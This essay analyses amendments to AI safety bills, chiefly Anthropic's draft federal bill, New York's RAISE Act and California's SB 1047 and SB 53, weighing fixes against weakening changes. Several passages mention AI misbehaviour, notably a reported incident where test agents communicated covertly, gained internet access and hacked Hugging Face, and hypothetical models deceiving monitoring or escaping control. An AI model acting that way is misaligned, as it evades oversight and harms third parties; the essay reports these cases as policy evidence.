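Anthropic replied to its critics within days. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The claim is plausible, because preemption clauses are hard to write. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, for instance, displaced state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. Bullock found that phrase in no existing preemption law. He suggested that the sponsors could clarify this by amendment if they meant to displace only the few state laws on catastrophic risk.

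One way to test Cimino's explanation is to compare the draft with what Anthropic had asked for before anyone criticised the draft. In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that either a government agency or private organisations "authorized and inspected by the government" should evaluate models. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The next table compares Anthropic's earlier positions with Cimino's reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

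| Disputed part of the draft | Earlier position | Reply to critics | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators certify themselves | The government authorises and inspects private evaluators | States should keep a role in setting evaluator standards | A choice, because the draft omits a central part of the June proposal |
| Commerce must persuade a court | The government can block models, with safeguards against abuse | Courts should apply "a meaningful standard" | A choice, because the company defends it |
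| States can't suspend a model | Any preemption should be narrow and come with a very strong federal standard | The company will revise the wording | Unclear until the new wording appears |
| Blocking requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No figure in the June essay | The figures come from California law, but it is probably time to re-evaluate them | A choice to borrow an existing definition |

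The last row shows how a borrowed definition can have a new effect. These figures help define the risks that developers must plan for and report on under SB 53, but in Anthropic's draft they determine when the government may stop a model. A threshold that is tolerable for a planning duty may be too high for an emergency power, because officials would have to show that a disaster of that size was imminent before they could act.

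Cimino's reply also conflicts with descriptions of the draft in two places. He said the aim was for the department to go to court "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", but the draft reportedly required a separate case and gave the assessment no special weight. He said the blocking power would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers, but Stanciuc reported that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Cimino described the company's intentions correctly, Anthropic would lose nothing by adding one sentence that preserves those powers and another that lets a court rely on the evaluator's findings.

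Which side the problems favour is also evidence. Critics identified four main weaknesses, all of which favoured developers: unlicensed evaluators, the heavy burden on the Commerce Department, the limits on states, and the lack of any power to update the rules. If drafting slips were equally likely to help or hurt developers, all four would help them only one time in sixteen. But the critics were looking for weaknesses and had little reason to publicise a slip that made the draft stricter, so the pattern is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

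Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want limits on the blocking power, because current arrangements leave companies open to arbitrary blocking. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access. Bullock, who favours federal regulation of frontier AI, called it a serious problem that the government had used powers not designed for such systems and had not given the company due process.

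The draft's court procedure went further than fixing this defect required. Mowshowitz pointed out that under workplace safety law, which Cimino had used as a comparison, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down at once and argue about it afterwards. Congress could allow that for a few days, require a prompt hearing, and tell the judge to weigh the danger of the model against the harm of blocking it. This would protect a company from a long arbitrary ban without leaving a dangerous model available while the court decides. Anthropic's procedure would be a mixed amendment to a bill that let the government block models freely.

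Amodei took a stricter position the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists five elements that effective legislation should have at a minimum: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. On preemption, he wrote that "any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, 2026). He added that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability.

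A federal floor lets states demand more than federal law does. The October draft would have displaced state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would have made federal law a ceiling in those areas. Replacing that ceiling with a floor would change what states can require, so if Anthropic adopts Amodei's position, it will be changing the substance of its proposal and not just clarifying the wording. The words "primarily" and "most areas" would still allow some preemption.

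Amodei wrote this after the backlash, so it is weaker evidence of what the company meant in October than his June essay. A company would disown the clause whether it had made an honest mistake or had been caught seeking favourable terms. A revised text would be better evidence, especially if it restored the states' powers without asking for something in return. Actions that require the company to give something up are also stronger evidence than statements. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, before any law required it. This suggests that the company takes outside evaluation seriously, though it does not explain why the draft left evaluators unlicensed.

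### Where motives mislead

People can accuse a company of self-interest whatever it proposes. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Four months later, critics accused Anthropic of using weak rules to protect its business. Either accusation could be true, but if people would accuse the company of self-interest in both cases, the accusation does not help distinguish a legitimate fix from a weakening amendment.

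It is more useful to ask how a particular change would affect the company that wants it. According to 404 Media, Amodei told the Trump administration that Anthropic had not backed SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest AI labs. SB 53 still covers Anthropic, so the exemption helped smaller competitors and gave Anthropic no direct relief. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have wanted the exemption simply to escape regulation. But the exemption still benefited the company by helping it answer the charge that it used regulation to crush start-ups. Amodei told KQED that he did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

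"Industry" is also too broad a label for a proposer. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other big tech companies over a Massachusetts state senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Someone who knows only that "tech companies" want to change the proposal knows little about whether the change would strengthen or weaken it.

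Advocates have their own interests, so a group may denounce a modest compromise to please its donors, or praise a badly weakened bill to get credit for passing a law. Advocates also want different things from the same bill. The safety group whose criticism Roll Call reported in June thought the Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while Bullock mainly objected to its preemption of state law. Congress could therefore satisfy one without winning the other's support.

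Reporters have an incentive to emphasise conflict, and a company secretly drafting a weak bill makes a better story than a draft with good security rules. Hashim's openly critical article gave the draft's stronger provisions a single sentence. People relying on news coverage would have known much more about the blocking power than about how the draft dealt with automated AI research, even though Amodei had named that research in June as one of four risks that justify blocking a model.

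## Reaching a verdict on a whole package of amendments

Legislators vote on a package of amendments as a whole, and counting its fixes and losses is a bad way to judge it. If a package contains nine fixes and one loss, but the loss is the deletion of every penalty, developers could ignore the entire bill.

One clause can also make up for the loss of another. If a bill drops a ban on dangerous releases but makes developers keep their published safety promises, some of the ban's effect survives. And if the governor demanded a weakening amendment in return for signing the bill, the alternative to the weaker law may have been no law.

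New York's RAISE Act raises all of these problems, and it went through four versions in nine months.

### Four versions of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) in June 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that in December Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with language almost identical to California's SB 53. Accounts of this proposal come from people who read it and described it to reporters. Hochul and the sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, then reached a deal on 19 December. The legislature carried out the deal by passing the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which Hochul signed in March 2026.

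In her signing memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul said the deal would make "certain clarifications". But the March bill repealed and replaced the entire article that the June bill had created. The Senate approved the March bill 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

The March text differs slightly from Hochul's memo. Under the memo, developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, so a company could have delayed the report by delaying its determination. The March text prevents this by also starting the 72 hours when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, as the June bill did. The memo also mentioned a clause that would have let developers describe the limits of their knowledge about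 models that unrelated people had modified. The March text omits this clause, though it doesn't stop developers from describing those limits in a report.

The June bill was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul did not sign the postponement to 2027 until 27 March, so on a literal reading the original act was in force for eight days.

### Comparing the texts

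The verdicts in this table compare the June bill with the March text.

| Part | June 2025 bill | December proposal | Deal at signing | March 2026 text | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Loss: releases well-funded labs with little revenue |
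| Bar on releasing dangerous models | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None | None | Mixed, with a large loss: a few words would have cured the bar's one defect |
| Safety framework | Must describe reasonable protections that would reduce the risk | Describes the developer's general approach | Describes in detail how the developer handles risks | As in the deal, and the developer must comply with it | Mixed: clearer contents, but no minimum quality |
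| Third-party audit | None | None | None | None | No change |
| Reportable incidents | Include thefts and failed safeguards that show an increased risk | Mostly those that have caused harm | Only more serious incidents | Mostly those that have caused harm | Loss: the state hears about many dangers too late |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if death is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Slightly stricter |
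| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Loss: cures no defect |
| New state office | None | None reported | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, with power to write rules and charge fees | Stricter |

The audit row contradicts two law firms. DWT listed a yearly independent audit among the act's requirements, and Cooley wrote that the March amendments had dropped both an audit and a section protecting whistleblowers. The June bill contains neither, because an earlier amendment had removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office said New York's labour law covered most of the same retaliation against whistleblowers. Comparing the March text with the bill as introduced therefore shows two extra losses that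 Hochul's negotiations did not cause.

Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) erred in the other direction, reporting that developers would be liable for cyberattacks that their systems enable. The March text creates no such liability. The attorney general can fine large developers for failing to publish or report what the act requires, making misleading statements, or breaking their own frameworks.

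The change in coverage mattered most for companies that spend heavily before they earn anything. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which was thought to be doing large training runs without revenue. Protecting small businesses is a weak reason to exempt a developer that has spent over $100 million on computing. However, the March text also removed the $100 million cost condition from the definition of a frontier model, leaving only the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This removal is a fix because whether the act covers a model no longer depends on the price of computing.

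The bill's ban on releasing dangerous models had the same plausible defect as SB 1047's, because read literally it could have covered a danger that no available test would have revealed. The bill partly fixed this by excluding harm that another person inflicts unless the developer could have foreseen and prevented it, but the exclusion did not cover harm a model causes on its own. Limiting the ban to risks the developer knew about or should have found would have fixed the rest.

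The cut in fines has no similar justification. The June amounts were maximums, and the bill tied each fine to the severity of the violation, so a clerical error would not have cost $10 million. For a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first fine fell from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%, and it is an even smaller share for larger companies. The March text also omits the June bill's clause letting the attorney general ask for a court order to stop a violation, although it preserves remedies under other laws.

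Two other losses attracted little attention. The June bill let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. It also made developers keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The March text contains neither duty, though it does make developers keep redacted information for five years.

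### The clause about distilled models

Some of the criticism concerned knowledge distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. The June bill counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Hochul's proposal omitted this provision. Lapowsky, whose article in Transformer revealed the proposal, reported that the provision was meant to reach companies like China's DeepSeek, and quoted a source who said, "They just let China off the hook."

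The June bill probably did less about such companies than the source believed. Its duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that spent $6 million distilling each model would have needed about 17 of them to reach that threshold.

Removing the clause was still a loss because it mattered for companies that were already large. Suppose a leading developer spends $10 million distilling its best model into a cheaper one that can also help design a virus. The June bill required a safety protocol for the cheaper model and banned its release if the risk was unreasonable. Under the March text, the cheaper model is not a frontier model unless its own training took more than 10²⁶ operations, so the developer does not have to publish a risk assessment for it.

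### Clauses that change each other's effect

The March text partly makes up for the lost ban on dangerous releases by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company has promised not to release a model that gives expert help with bioweapons, releasing one breaks the law. But the company decides what to promise and can later change the promise, with 30 days to publish the modified framework and its reasons. It could therefore weaken its promise, release the model the next day and explain the change a month later. It would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it released the model, so the public might at least learn about the danger.

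The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' best-known success in the negotiations, but its value depends on which incidents developers have to report. The deadline was restored without the old definition of an incident, so New York got faster reports about a much smaller set of events. Under the March text, as under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts only if someone is hurt. The same condition applies to losing control of a model. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

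An incident from July 2026 shows the difference. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got internet access and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If the June bill had been in force and had covered the model, this would probably have been a reportable failure of OpenAI's controls. Under the March text, OpenAI could argue that nobody was injured and that the agents had not deceived it.

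The word "large" in the clause on fines also weakened several duties. The March text requires all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to publish basic facts about new models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) mentioned incident reporting for "both big and small models". But the clause on fines applies only to "large" frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

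The new office could undo some of the damage. It can write rules and may consider requiring more reports or publications, so it could perhaps ask for reports about stolen models. It probably could not bring back the ban on dangerous releases or raise the fines, because those are not reporting requirements. Its effectiveness will also depend on its staff. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers that fail to register can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

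The following table shows how the two texts treat six cases.

| Case | June 2025 bill | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| A lab with no revenue spends $300 million on a model that can help make a bioweapon, then releases it | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Legal if the lab publishes basic facts about the model |
| A large developer's tests find the same ability, its framework does not rule out release, and it releases the model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Legal if the developer publishes a summary of the results |
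| Spies copy a dangerous model, and nobody is hurt | Report within 72 hours | No report |
| A model deceives its developer's monitoring during ordinary work and shows a greater risk of catastrophe | Probably report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| A large developer uses a dangerous unreleased model to write its own software | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Legal, but the framework must cover such use and the office gets regular summaries of any risk assessments |
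| A model could escape its developer's control and kill 60 people | Below the bill's threshold of 100 | Counts as a catastrophic risk |

The fifth case follows from a change to the definition of "deploy". In the June bill, the term included a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing. In the March text, it means making the model available to others. The old ban therefore covered internal use, for which the new law mostly requires information.

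Overall, the amendments weakened the bill. They improved the state's ability to supervise large developers and widened the definition of catastrophic risk. But they also removed the only rule that directly stopped a company from releasing or using a model it should have known was dangerous, and better reporting cannot fully replace that rule.

### How much consistency with California required

Tech lobbyists argued that state bills should be uniform so that companies would know what to expect. This is a good argument when two states want the same information in different forms. If California requires a framework arranged by ten topics and New York requires a protocol arranged by five, a company has to write two documents about the same precautions, and the public gains little from the second.

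A useful test of each change is whether a company that obeyed New York's original rule would break California's law or have to do the same work twice. Adopting California's list of topics and its definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk passes this test. Matching California's law sometimes made New York's stricter, for example by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50.

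The same argument does not justify most of the losses:

- **The ban on dangerous releases.** California has no such ban, but a company that withholds a dangerous model in New York breaks no Californian rule.
- **The fines.** A higher maximum fine does not change what a company has to do. It matters only to companies that break the law.
- **The revenue threshold.** SB 53 does not require a lab with little revenue to write a framework. If New York required one, the lab would have no Californian framework for it to conflict with.
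- **The minimum quality of frameworks.** A company could have written one document that covered California's topics and also described protections good enough for New York.

The definition of an incident is a closer case. With two definitions, a company would have to check every incident against both. But New York could have accepted California's report for incidents that both states cover and asked for an additional report only for thefts and failed safeguards.

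The negotiators did not treat uniformity as essential either. They kept a 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days, and added registration, fees and a rule-making office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal summary, calls some of the provisions "a marked departure" from California's law. Matching that law completely would also have required special whistleblower protections for AI workers, which SB 53 has and the March text lacks. Companies may consider New York's general labour law an adequate substitute, but the same reasoning would have allowed other differences.

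Copying a law that already binds the same companies also adds little protection. Lapowsky pointed out that the main benefit of repeating SB 53 in New York would be letting a second attorney general punish violations. One of her sources saw little difference between signing the December proposal and vetoing the bill. The final deal added more than a second enforcer, but mainly faster reporting, fines for repeat violations and supervision.

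### The lobbying and the competing claims

Both sides spent or raised money. Transformer reported that the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts in New York worth over $250,000 in 2025. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads about the RAISE Act, and the ads were shown more than six million times. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an attack ad against Bores, who was running for Congress. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores also held one, which raised $250,000 for her campaign.

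These facts make it plausible that political pressure shaped the proposal, but they don't show which clauses it shaped. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations had any effect. Lapowsky's sources said that the proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, because the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. If that is right, it would be a mistake to treat the whole redline as a list of what the industry wanted. Bores told Transformer that some AI companies had given substantial comments on early drafts, while some of the investors who later fought the bill had given none.

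Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, called the rewrite a "gutting" of the bill. After the deal, Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country" (*Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had campaigned for the bill, called the signing "a key victory".

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different texts and use different comparisons. Dayen wrote before the deal, when the proposal still had a 15-day deadline and a flat maximum fine of $1 million. He compared it with the June bill, and he was right that the ban on dangerous releases had gone. Gounardes compared the final deal with other states' laws. His claim was defensible in December 2025 if reporting speed, repeat fines and regulatory powers matter most, but California had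 whistleblower protections and its law took effect a year earlier. Since July 2026, Illinois has had a good claim to the title because it requires audits.

### Calculating whether a concession was worth it

The sponsors had to decide how much to give up for Hochul's signature. A simple formula can organise that decision:

**Expected protection = chance of enactment × chance of surviving in court × protection in force**

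Suppose the original bill would provide 100 units of protection if it became law and survived in court. It has a 30% chance of enactment and then a 70% chance of surviving in court, so its expected protection is 0.3 × 0.7 × 100 = 21. The amended bill would provide only 50 units, but it has a 90% chance at each stage, so its expected protection is 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 = 40.5. On these invented numbers, the amended bill offers almost twice the expected protection.

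The next table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the two bills tied.

| Input | Illustrative value | Value at which the bills tie |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill's chance of enactment | 30% | 58% |
| Original bill's chance in court | 70% | None: even 100% gives only 30 |
| Original bill's protection | 100 | 193 |
| Amended bill's chance of enactment | 90% | 47% |
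| Amended bill's chance in court | 90% | 47% |
| Amended bill's protection | 50 | 26 |

Of these, the original bill's chance of enactment is the most likely to reverse the result, because outsiders can't easily tell a real veto threat from a bluff. In October 2025, insiders told Transformer that they thought a veto was unlikely. By December, a source described Hochul's message as "Take it or leave it", and MultiState reported that she had threatened a veto. She vetoed a health privacy bill around the time of the signing, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*, so the threat was credible.

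The post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* cited a prediction market that put the bill's chance of becoming law at 80% as of 8 December. That figure included heavily amended versions, so the chance of Hochul accepting the June text unchanged must have been lower. The tipping point of 58% is consistent with this evidence.

The gap between the two versions' chances in court is also hard to justify for the RAISE Act, since both make companies publish documents about risk and could face a similar free-speech challenge. If both had an 80% chance, the amended bill would still score higher, 36 to 24.

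### Counting what California already provided

The formula can mislead if it counts protection that people already had as a benefit of New York's law. Suppose California's SB 53 already provides 40 of the 50 units that the amended RAISE Act offers. The amended act then adds only 10, so its expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The original adds 60, for an expected benefit of 0.3 × 0.7 × 60 = 12.6. The original now has the higher expected benefit, although the chances of enactment and of surviving in court have not changed. This reversal happens once SB 53 provides more than 32.5 of the units. The more New York's law duplicates California's, the stronger the case for holding out for the original.

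A law that duplicates California's can still be valuable as a backup if California repeals its law or fails to enforce it. It offers little protection against preemption or a constitutional ruling, because whatever defeats one law would probably defeat the other.

The formula also compares only the June bill and the final deal, but the sponsors could have accepted the December proposal at once. If that proposal was worth 35 units and the final deal 50, bargaining was worthwhile as long as it left Hochul at least 70% as likely to sign, because 35 is 70% of 50. City & State described an apparent stalemate, so the sponsors did take some risk, but on these numbers they were probably right to take it.

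New York's unusual procedure gave the legislature another choice. Once Hochul signed the original text on 19 December, its chance of enactment was 100%, and the legislature could have kept it by refusing to pass the agreed amendments. With the illustrative numbers for surviving in court and for protection, keeping the original would have been worth 1 × 0.7 × 100 = 70, while passing the amendments would be worth 1 × 0.9 × 50 = 45. But a governor who had been cheated would probably veto more bills in future, and a calculation about one bill leaves that out.

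### Why a good trade is still a loss

Losing the ban on dangerous releases weakened the bill, even if the deal was the best available. A higher chance of enactment gave the sponsors a reason to accept the weaker clause, but it does not make a dangerous model safer to release, so the change was a concession.

The distinction between weakening a bill and fixing it matters when legislators elsewhere copy the law. New York's bargain depended on Hochul, her deadline and the threat of a veto. Legislators in a state whose governor would sign a ban on dangerous releases have no reason to leave it out, but they might if they believed New York had merely clarified its bill.

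Knowing which clauses the sponsors gave up only to get a signature also matters for later changes in New York. From 2028, the new office must publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the act, and its staff can check whether the political obstacle to those clauses still exists. Such obstacles can disappear quickly. In September 2026, nine months after the deal that dropped the ban, Spangler reported that Hochul was open to investigating safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

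## How often critics and advocates misjudge amendments

No published study appears to have measured how often people mistake legitimate fixes to AI bills for weakening amendments, or the reverse, so any percentage for critics or advocates would be a guess. But some public verdicts can be checked against later drafts, prices and events, and researchers have measured related things in the US Congress and the European Parliament.

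### Public verdicts and what happened next

Many of the verdicts date from the week after Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024, when *AI #78* (Mowshowitz, 2024) collected reactions from across the debate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wanted a strong bill, wrote that the state could now basically use the bill only after something really bad had happened. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, wrote that the attorney general could no longer sue companies for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

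The table compares dated claims with later evidence. "Open" means that the deciding evidence does not exist yet.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Later evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Mowshowitz | The new coverage test leaves SB 1047 "severely weakened" | The test released cheaper models that match the leaders, possibly including GPT-5 | Right about the direction; the size is uncertain |
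| June 2024 | Mowshowitz | It is "Obvious Nonsense" that the shutdown rule still threatens open models | Two weeks later, a committee's rewrite left one clause ambiguous | Overtaken by the next draft |
| June 2024 | Assembly privacy committee | Its amendments "clarify and strengthen" SB 1047 | They tightened auditing but removed the ban on dangerous training runs | Half right |
| August 2024 | Platformer | The industry won significant concessions | The package cut fines before harm, but also contained fixes and stricter rules | Right but incomplete |
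| August 2024 | Calvin, for a sponsor | The cut in fines "clarifies and narrows" liability | Even a developer with no safety framework could escape a fine until harm was done or imminent | Right about "narrows", wrong about "clarifies" |
| August 2024 | Marcus | The state can basically use the bill only after a disaster | The attorney general could seek a court order over any violation | Wrong, though most fines did have to wait |
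| August 2024 | Ball | The Frontier Model Division survives "in all but name" | Another body kept its rule-making, but nobody had to review developers' statements | Half right |
| August 2024 | Mowshowitz | By January 2027, 3 × 10²⁵ operations will cost under $10 million | About $24 million at March 2026 rental prices | Almost certainly wrong |
| August 2024 | Mowshowitz | By January 2027, 10²⁶ operations will cost under $100 million | $82 million on a one-year contract, $139 million at one provider's list price | Depends on the price used |
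| September 2024 | Brookings | SB 1047 originally defined covered models by computing power alone | The May text also covered models that would perform as well as larger ones | Wrong |
| 2025 and 2026 | Opponents of audits | Audits are premature because standards and auditors are lacking | Illinois enacted them anyway, starting in 2028 | Open |
| September 2025 | Trade groups | SB 53 allows a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error" | The text sets that maximum but ties the amount to severity | True but misleading |
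| December 2025 | Dayen | Hochul's proposal is a "gutting" of the RAISE Act | The ban on dangerous releases went, but the final deal restored the 72-hour deadline | Right about the ban |
| December 2025 | Transformer's source | Dropping the clause on distilled models "let China off the hook" | The clause reached only developers that had spent over $100 million on training | Mostly wrong |
| December 2025 | Hochul | The RAISE deal makes "certain clarifications" | The new text replaced the whole article and dropped the ban | Wrong |
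| December 2025 | Gounardes | New York has "the strongest law in the country" | Illinois required yearly audits seven months later | Defensible then, doubtful now |
| 2026 | Cooley | The March amendments to the RAISE Act dropped an audit | An earlier amendment had already removed it | Wrong |

Marcus, Véliz and Brookings all overlooked the attorney general's power under SB 1047 to ask for a court order before any harm occurred. Mowshowitz mentioned that power in the same newsletter that quoted Marcus and Véliz, so the correct reading was available at the time. The three may have got the error from one another, which is a reason not to count it as three independent errors.

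Mowshowitz's forecasts about computing costs are unusual because he gave a date and a figure. At Clark's rate of work per chip, 3 × 10²⁵ operations take about 10.4 million chip-hours, so the rental price of an H100 would have to fall below $1 an hour for the job to cost less than $10 million. The price was $2.35 in March 2026 and seems to have risen since. Newer chips may do the work more cheaply, but they would have to cut the cost by nearly 60%. His forecast for 10²⁶ operations is harder to score because neither he nor the bill specified a type of contract.

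His verdict on the shutdown rule failed for a different reason. He was judging the text of 5 June. The privacy committee's 20 June text limited the duty to shut down derivative models to those "controlled by a developer", but put no such limit on the duty to shut down "a covered model". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, later argued that the rule would destroy open-source AI. Brookings, which checked four kinds of claims by the bill's opponents, found this one "more ambiguous" than the others. The August amendments added the missing limit. Anyone judging a bill should therefore name the version, since a later draft can make the verdict false.

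People who check others' claims can also make mistakes. Until August, SB 1047 set a minimum amount of computing for fine-tuning but no minimum cost. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right about the wording when it said the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which Brookings treated as a misreading. Reaching the computing minimum was expensive, however, so the bill did not cover cheap fine-tuning.

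### Did opponents claim that nothing had changed?

Some of the bill's supporters, including Kat Woods, portrayed its opponents as complaining as loudly as they had before the amendments. Mowshowitz disagreed. He found that most of the opponents he respected had acknowledged the improvement and that many of the others had gone quiet.

The opponents he quoted did not claim the bill was unchanged. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called it "considerably better than it was before" but still opposed it. She explained that legislators had "weakened or clarified many of the key regulations", which puts losses and fixes in one category. Ball made the stronger claim that his main criticisms had hardly changed since he first read the bill.

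One check on such claims is to count how many of the critics' requests the legislature met. Mowshowitz went through 15 requests in Anthropic's July letter. By his count, the legislature met eight fully or almost fully, met five in part and refused two. It kept the duty on cloud companies to identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which matched an existing rule for cybersecurity incidents. The amendments clearly changed a lot, but the count doesn't show whether they were fixes, because Anthropic had asked for both repairs and cuts.

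Other critics changed their minds. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who had said the bill went too far, now called it "a very reasonable bill". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said successive drafts had resolved his two main concerns, although he did not fully endorse the bill. These reactions are evidence that the critics' objections to particular defects were sincere.

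### Disagreements that are not errors

Buterin's first concern was that a fixed computing threshold would gradually cover everything as computing got cheaper. The $100 million condition prevented that, so he saw it as a fix. Mowshowitz thought the same change severely weakened the bill. They agreed about what the amendment did, but not about whether the bill should cover more models each year. Researchers who marked either of them wrong would be measuring agreement with their own view of the bill's purpose.

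Other verdicts can't be checked because Newsom vetoed SB 1047. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in *AI #78*, thought the August changes left the bill unlikely to reduce risk materially. Mowshowitz thought the amended bill did less good than the previous version but was more likely to pass and had a better ratio of benefits to costs. No developer ever had to obey either version, so there is no evidence of their effects. The veto also doesn't refute Mowshowitz's view that the amendments improved the bill's chances, since they could have improved without the bill becoming law.

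A prediction in Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* looks easier to test. It called SB 1047 "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". Illinois has since enacted yearly audits and fines that do not depend on harm, which the final SB 1047 mostly lacked. But SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and accounts of the Illinois law's main duties include no such ban. Which of the two is better depends on how much someone values each of these provisions.

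### Which way the errors lean

Most of the errors in the table helped the speaker's case. Hochul, Calvin and the privacy committee were defending packages, and each described a loss as a clarification or left it out. Marcus and Transformer's source disliked the amendments and overstated what they removed. Mowshowitz's forecast of rapidly falling prices also made the new exemptions look larger than they turned out to be. Ball opposed the whole bill and understated how much of it had been removed.

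There are exceptions. Brookings defended SB 1047, but it left out the similar-performance test and so made one of the changes that weakened the bill most look like a sensible adjustment for small companies. Cooley had no obvious reason to falsely claim that an audit requirement had been removed, and probably compared the wrong versions.

The table's seventeen rows can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they leave out the many dull edits that both sides probably judged correctly. People rarely make public statements about amendments that everybody accepts, and reporters prefer to quote the strongest statements. The lean may be real, but the table can't show how large it is or which side leans more.

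### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its first year provides little evidence of whether dropping the audits was wise, because the first audit would not have been due until 2030.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which supports the critics' warning that serious failures can occur without an injury. The break-in is weaker evidence about the reporting clause that legislators narrowed in September 2025, because that clause concerned access to a developer's own model weights, and the agents broke into another company.

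### Alleged killer amendments in Congress

Political scientists have tested the related accusation that an amendment is a "killer amendment," one that makes a bill fail even though a majority supported the bill before the change. Legislators often warn about such amendments, so researchers can compare the warnings with what happened to the bills.

An amendment can defeat a bill that would otherwise pass. Suppose a legislature has three equal blocs and is voting on money for new schools. The southern bloc wants the money but would rather have no bill than one that requires desegregation. The northern bloc likes the bill and would like it more with that requirement. The third bloc opposes the bill in either form. The southern and northern blocs would pass the original bill. But if the northern bloc and the opponents first vote to add the desegregation requirement, the southern bloc then joins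 the opponents to defeat the amended bill.

This is roughly the standard account of the Powell Amendment to a school construction bill in the 1950s. The northern bloc could have saved the bill by voting against an amendment it liked, but members may be unwilling to do that if their voters would see it as a betrayal.

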